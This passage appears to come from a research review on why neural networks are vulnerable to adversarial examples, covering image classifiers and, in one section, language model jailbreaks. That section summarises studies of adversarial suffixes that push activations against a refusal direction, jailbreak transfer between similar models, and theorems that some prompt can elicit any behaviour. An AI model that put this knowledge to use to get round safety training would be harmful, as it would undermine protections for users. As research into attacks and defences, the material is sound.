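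Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its internal representation in a randomly rotated form. Any attack on the input works equally well on both. An attack that changes the first network's representation has only cos θ times the effect on the second, where θ is the angle between the direction that matters in the first network and its rotated version. In H dimensions, the size of cos θ averages about

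√(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096 this is 0.012, so the effect on the second network is about 1% as large, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

Their experiments fit this explanation. Changes to pixels transferred among ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seeds, while changes to inner layers mostly did not. Perturbed embeddings did not transfer between independently developed language models, but they did transfer between versions of one model that had received different further training.

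Gupta and colleagues argue that, for a vision-language model, an image is more like a change to its representation than like ordinary input. But two models that computed the same function would share every pixel attack, so the poor transfer means that these models respond differently to perturbed images. The adapter, which converts image features into a form the language model can use, is a likely reason, because attacks optimised on its output did transfer. Like the poor transfer between supervised and contrastive image networks, this result is evidence against the idea that similar training data are enough to give models the same weaknesses. It does not contradict theories of why a single model is vulnerable.

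### Do meaningless suffixes contain features?

Automated searches often produce suffixes that look like gibberish to people but make a model comply with a harmful request. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether these suffixes are features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. They searched for suffixes that made a model answer harmless questions in a certain style, then added them to harmful requests. With Llama 2, a suffix for point-by-point answers led to harmful responses 67.8% of the time, whereas one for poetry never did. With Mistral, which was less strictly trained, the rates were 88.3% for point-by-point answers and 66.8% for poetry.

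The researchers also did the reverse, searching for suffixes that caused harmful answers and testing them on harmless questions. Some suffixes gave the answers a recognisable style, such as one resembling basic programming, but others had no effect they could identify.

This shows that a suffix can carry a consistent instruction that people can't read. It is weaker evidence than the relabelling experiment on images, in which a new network learned to classify clean photographs from perturbations alone. The equivalent for text would be to train a new model on prompts whose only clue to the label is an adversarial suffix, then test it on ordinary prompts.

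Adversarial suffixes made for one request often work on others. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tested them on 100 harmful requests. For each model, they computed a refusal direction, the average internal activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. In three of the four models, the best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the activation against this direction. Increasing this push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3 to 37, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

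A single direction shared by many requests would explain why one suffix works on all of them, much as shared boundary directions explain universal perturbations on images. But the finding partly redescribes success, since a model that has stopped refusing will probably have activations that look less like refusal. Rewarding a larger push during the search provides some causal evidence, because it raised the success rate on one model from 1.4% to 2.1%, although rewarding it too strongly lowered the rate.

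The refusal direction belongs to one model, so it doesn't explain why the same jailbreak works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They measured similarity by how often two models placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. Jailbreaks always transferred strongly between highly similar models, while transfer between less similar models varied.

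They then trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless questions, which made their representations more similar and increased transfer. Imitation may have changed other things as well, and transfer did not rise in step with similarity. Still, the results support the idea, shared by the feature account, that models have common weaknesses because they learn similar things.

### Model size and adversarial training

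In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification, such as recognising spam, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

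Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks it cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, so the drop in accuracy familiar from image models did not appear in these tasks.

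After training on adversarial suffixes, larger models also resisted the same kind of attack when it came slightly before the end of the prompt, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. At any fixed model size, doubling both sides' computation favored the attacker, although this advantage shrank as models grew.

These experiments do not test the law of robustness, because Howe and colleagues measured neither smoothness nor label noise.

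*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model's resistance also depends on the attacker's ability. In the study, language models tried to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Theories based on a perturbation budget don't account for the attacker's skill. The closest counterpart is the game studied by Gluch and colleagues, where the result depends on how much computation each side has.

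### Theories made for language models

Wolf and others proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will make that behaviour likely. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. Each sentence of the prompt shifts the weight towards whichever component was more likely to produce it. If the bad component starts with a small weight α and each sentence is e^β times as likely under it, then after n sentences the odds in its favour are about

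α·e^(βn).

If β = 1 and α is one in a million, 14 sentences make the odds slightly better than even, and 19 raise the probability above 99%. If safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attack would need only 7 more sentences.

The conclusion depends on the mixture assumption. A real model might learn to refuse suspicious prompts, in which case adding more such sentences would not help the attacker. The theorem also excludes behaviours with a probability of exactly zero, and it proves that a prompt exists without showing how hard it is to find.

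*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a statistical analysis of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Under its assumptions, a model that learns this text well can also reproduce the harmful behaviour in it. Safety training can't rule out jailbreaks, because it doesn't concentrate the model's output on safe responses. The argument is weaker for harmful material that developers remove before training. Neither theory explains why short, meaningless suffixes can jailbreak a model.

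Both theories fit the observation that repeated attempts often succeed. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.0001 and 10,000 attempts, this is 63%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports experiments with about that many attempts on 400 harmful requests, using mid-sized open models. An attempt eventually succeeded for most requests but not all, so the data can't show whether every request has a successful prompt. Contrary to earlier work, the success rate did not follow a fixed power law.

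### Explanations that do not carry over or remain untested

Concentration theorems for spheres and cubes do not apply to text, because they assume a continuous space and tokens are discrete. A version for strings of independent symbols could measure distance by the number of replaced tokens. But the words in a sentence depend strongly on one another, so it doesn't cover natural prompts either.

The off-manifold account applies more easily to attacks on embeddings than to attacks on tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens provides only 50,000 points in the embedding space, and nearly every continuous perturbation leads away from them. An attack that replaces tokens stays on these points, although the resulting sequence may be unlike anything people write. Salvatore and colleagues measured the size of a machine concept in input space for images, which would also be possible with embeddings but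 has no obvious equivalent for tokens.

The theorems about gradient training cover small classifiers, not chat models trained in several stages. The superposition experiments described earlier used toy networks and image classifiers, so they do not establish whether superposition contributes to jailbreaks. Computational hardness could apply to text as well as images, since the cryptographic tasks already use strings of discrete symbols, but nobody has shown that learning to refuse harmful requests reliably is computationally hard.

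## Whether there is one cause or several

Since 2025, two groups have proposed something close to a single cause. Salvatore and colleagues call the high dimension of perceptual manifolds the fundamental reason adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could in theory explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of, including transfer, the noise-like look of perturbations and the interpretability of robust networks. They think it may be a primary cause, but say their experiments cannot measure how much it contributes.

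If either view were fully right, one measurable quantity would predict how vulnerable a network is to every kind of attack, and lowering it would protect against them all.

### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

An ordinary targeted attack changes an image x, whose true label is y, so as to lower the loss L(f, x, t) of a network f for a wrong label t. Nakkiran lowered a different sum:

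L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

Here f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The second term rewards perturbations that leave these ten networks' answers correct, so the search has to find one that fools f alone.

In a simplified linear picture, the direction that pushes f towards the wrong label is s + p, where s is shared by all the networks and p is specific to f. The ten other networks push back towards the true label. Their shared part cancels s, and the parts specific to each network mostly cancel one another, leaving mainly p.

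On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled f 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its attacks produced the target label in a newly trained network. Nakkiran's attack fooled f almost as often, at 98.6%, but transferred only 0.8% of the time. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the transfer rate was 82.5% for PGD and 1.7% for Nakkiran's attack. The new network was not one of the ten used in the search, so Nakkiran's perturbations were specific to f.

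Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on images with ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations gave clean test images their correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time. With the non-transferring perturbations, these figures were 2.5% and 75.9%. The network in this second case had learned to associate the visible patterns with the shifted labels and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

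In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist alongside useful fragile patterns, but argued that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability that comes from the useful patterns. They also took the result to support their account of transfer, because new networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. The new dataset fell on the trend line they had found across five architectures.

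The same network can therefore fail on the same image in two ways, only one of which it shares with other networks. This doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, because in the experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, superposition alone produced both attacks that rarely transferred and attacks that nearly always did.

Nakkiran's other example is harder to fit into the feature account. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, so the data contain no obvious fragile pattern. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran attributes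 the vulnerability to the wrong labels, because fitting them requires a function that changes steeply. The law of robustness is based on the same idea.

### Conflicts between kinds of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can resist several kinds of attack. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget has a fixed total amount of change, and may spread it over all coordinates or spend it on one. They used the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature of +1 or −1 and many weak ones. With the same numbers as in the section on accuracy, two simple classifiers have these accuracies:

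| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.108 | ℓ1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Only the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The ℓ1 attacker uses its whole budget to flip the strong feature. That budget hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which is typically about 166, whereas the ℓ∞ attacker can shift that sum by 332.

No other classifier does better on average. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak features of a class +1 input to look like class −1, and the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a class −1 input. The two altered inputs then have exactly the same distribution, so any increase in a classifier's accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. Its accuracy averaged over the two attacks therefore cannot exceed 50%, which it could achieve by always giving the same answer.

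Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to small shifts or rotations. A shift or rotation can move the strong feature to another position and hide it among the weak ones. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the attack, and a network that learned only features robust to one attack could be vulnerable to another.

The conflict on photographs is milder. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against a single attack kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 changes of 7.84. Without any conflict, one network could have withstood both attacks on up to 66.2% of images, but the best network trained on both reached 61.1%. Combining ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts gave 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%.

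Some of this loss probably comes from the training method rather than from an unavoidable conflict. The networks trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the problem was generalising to new ones. On MNIST, networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This stops ℓ∞ attacks, which cannot push a black pixel over the threshold. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so attacks that rely on gradients fail to find the changes that would work, and the network looks safer than it is. Training methods have continued to improve, and *S2O* (2026) reports the best accuracy yet against all three norms at once on CIFAR-10, for two sets of limits on perturbation size.

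Later studies tested many more attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the accuracy of networks trained against one attack and tested on twelve, including colour changes, artificial snow and spatial distortion, which moves pixels slightly.

| Trained against | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Spatial distortion | Average of twelve | All twelve at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
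| ℓ2 | 83.95% | 7.57% | 5.27% | 46.03% | 0.51% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.71% | 58.39% | 43.49% | 61.67% | 13.2% |
| Spatial distortion | 77.58% | 1.45% | 69.81% | 45.25% | 1.04% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept between 31% and 83% accuracy under each of the other eleven attacks. If the twelve attacks succeeded independently of one another on correctly classified images, only about 1% of images would survive all of them. If they always succeeded on the same images, about 31% would survive. The actual figure was 13.2%, between the two, so the sets of images on which different attacks succeed overlap, but far from completely.

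Training on one type of attack can also protect against another type without the reverse being true. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks by briefly training a network on one attack and measuring how its robustness to the others changed. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, such as natural-looking corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

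A network that withstands each of several attacks may still fail against a combination of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller ℓ∞ change, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

### Changes that networks wrongly ignore

Besides reacting to changes they should ignore, networks also fail to react to changes that should alter their output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an ImageNet classifier that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the image. The first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, and only these determine the classifier's decision. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The picture looked like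 the second image, but the network gave it the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet152.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the available evidence. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers ignored in classification, while the main network learns to make that impossible.

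Their changes had no size limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the same failure occurs within the size limits that robust networks are meant to withstand. They altered MNIST digits by up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to turn them into other digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. The label people gave changed for 37 of the 100 images altered automatically and 44 of the 50 edited by hand.

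They then tested a network that was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of this size. On the hand-edited images, its labels matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, and the edits had often made that label wrong.

Undefended networks did better than adversarially trained ones on images altered in ways that changed people's answers. Among the automatically altered digits that changed people's answers at a perturbation budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. This comparison uses only about 20 images, but networks trained with larger budgets also agreed with people less often.

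A two-feature example shows how robust training can cause the problem. Suppose the true class depends only on the sign of a feature that is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, +1 or −1, is unrelated to the class in general but usually matches it in the dataset. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second, so robust training favours the second. The resulting classifier's output then stays the same when the first feature changes sign, although the true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST contains such overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but is a poor guide in general.

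These failures are adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because the network's answer is wrong for the altered image, but not under the corrupted-instance definition, which adversarial training uses and which counts the same answer as correct. No single budget avoids both problems, because some harmless changes are larger than some changes that alter the class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task.

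The MNIST budgets are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so excessive invariance probably explains few failures of current photograph classifiers. But it rules out the strongest form of the single-cause view, since an intervention that reduces one kind of error can increase another. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) argues that "adversarial example" refers to a series of model limitations, some of them possibly undiscovered.

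### One mechanism at several levels

A more modest single-cause view covers only small changes that do not alter the true class. Such an attack succeeds when a change within the allowed size reduces the correct class's lead in score to zero. Vulnerability therefore always depends on how large the lead is and how steeply it can fall. Many of the proposed causes could be stages in producing a small or steeply falling lead: patterns in the data, what the network learns from them through gradient training, how the layers represent them, and where the decision boundary ends up.

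Some accounts overlap by definition, so the same failure can be a tilted boundary in one account and a non-robust feature in another. Nakkiran objects that, under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, every robust feature has a non-robust partner that agrees with it on all natural data. The tilted rule for cats and dogs, x₁ + 50x₂, is such a partner of the upright rule x₁. It counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though x₂ is always zero in the data.

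Stevinson and colleagues propose a causal chain that links the levels. Correlations in the data determine how features share dimensions, which determines how the features interfere, and this interference determines which perturbations work and whether they transfer. They present this account as a complement to the other explanations. Elimadi links the levels differently, proposing that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features. But in Elimadi's first experiment, all 100 features had the same strength and rarity, so none was more fragile than another in the data. Adversarial training still discarded more of them than ordinary training did. Adversarial training can therefore reduce superposition without a separate class of fragile features.

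The best evidence for several causes is that remedies that work in one simple setting fail in another. Stopping training early keeps the network robust on Nakkiran's black and white images. Smaller initial weights help when the data lie in a flat subspace, but not when the data form clusters. A different activation function helps in the clustered case. Widening the hidden layer removed the adversarial examples in Stevinson and colleagues' task, but networks of any width remain vulnerable in the model with clustered data.

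Adversarial training may help in all these settings, but that would not show that they share a cause, because it penalises successful attacks whatever made them possible. It also changes many properties of a network at once, which makes correlations hard to interpret. Among the networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. But images sampled from those manifolds also had a mix of frequencies closer to that of photographs, and robust networks have more meaningful gradients and losses that are closer to linear. Any of these properties could predict robustness on its own, and the correlations don't establish which of them, if any, causes it.

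Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why robust networks compress the whole manifold instead of just ignoring certain patterns. But their sampling method tends to give a lower dimension for any network that is harder to fool, including one that only ignores faint patterns.

For small changes, a single description fits all the cases, but the evidence favours several underlying causes. Nakkiran's method could help measure how much each cause contributes in photograph classifiers. Researchers could apply one remedy at a time, such as smaller initial weights or cleaner labels, and measure both the smallest perturbation that fools many networks and the smallest that fools only one. If a remedy increased only one of these sizes, the two kinds of perturbation would have at least partly different causes.
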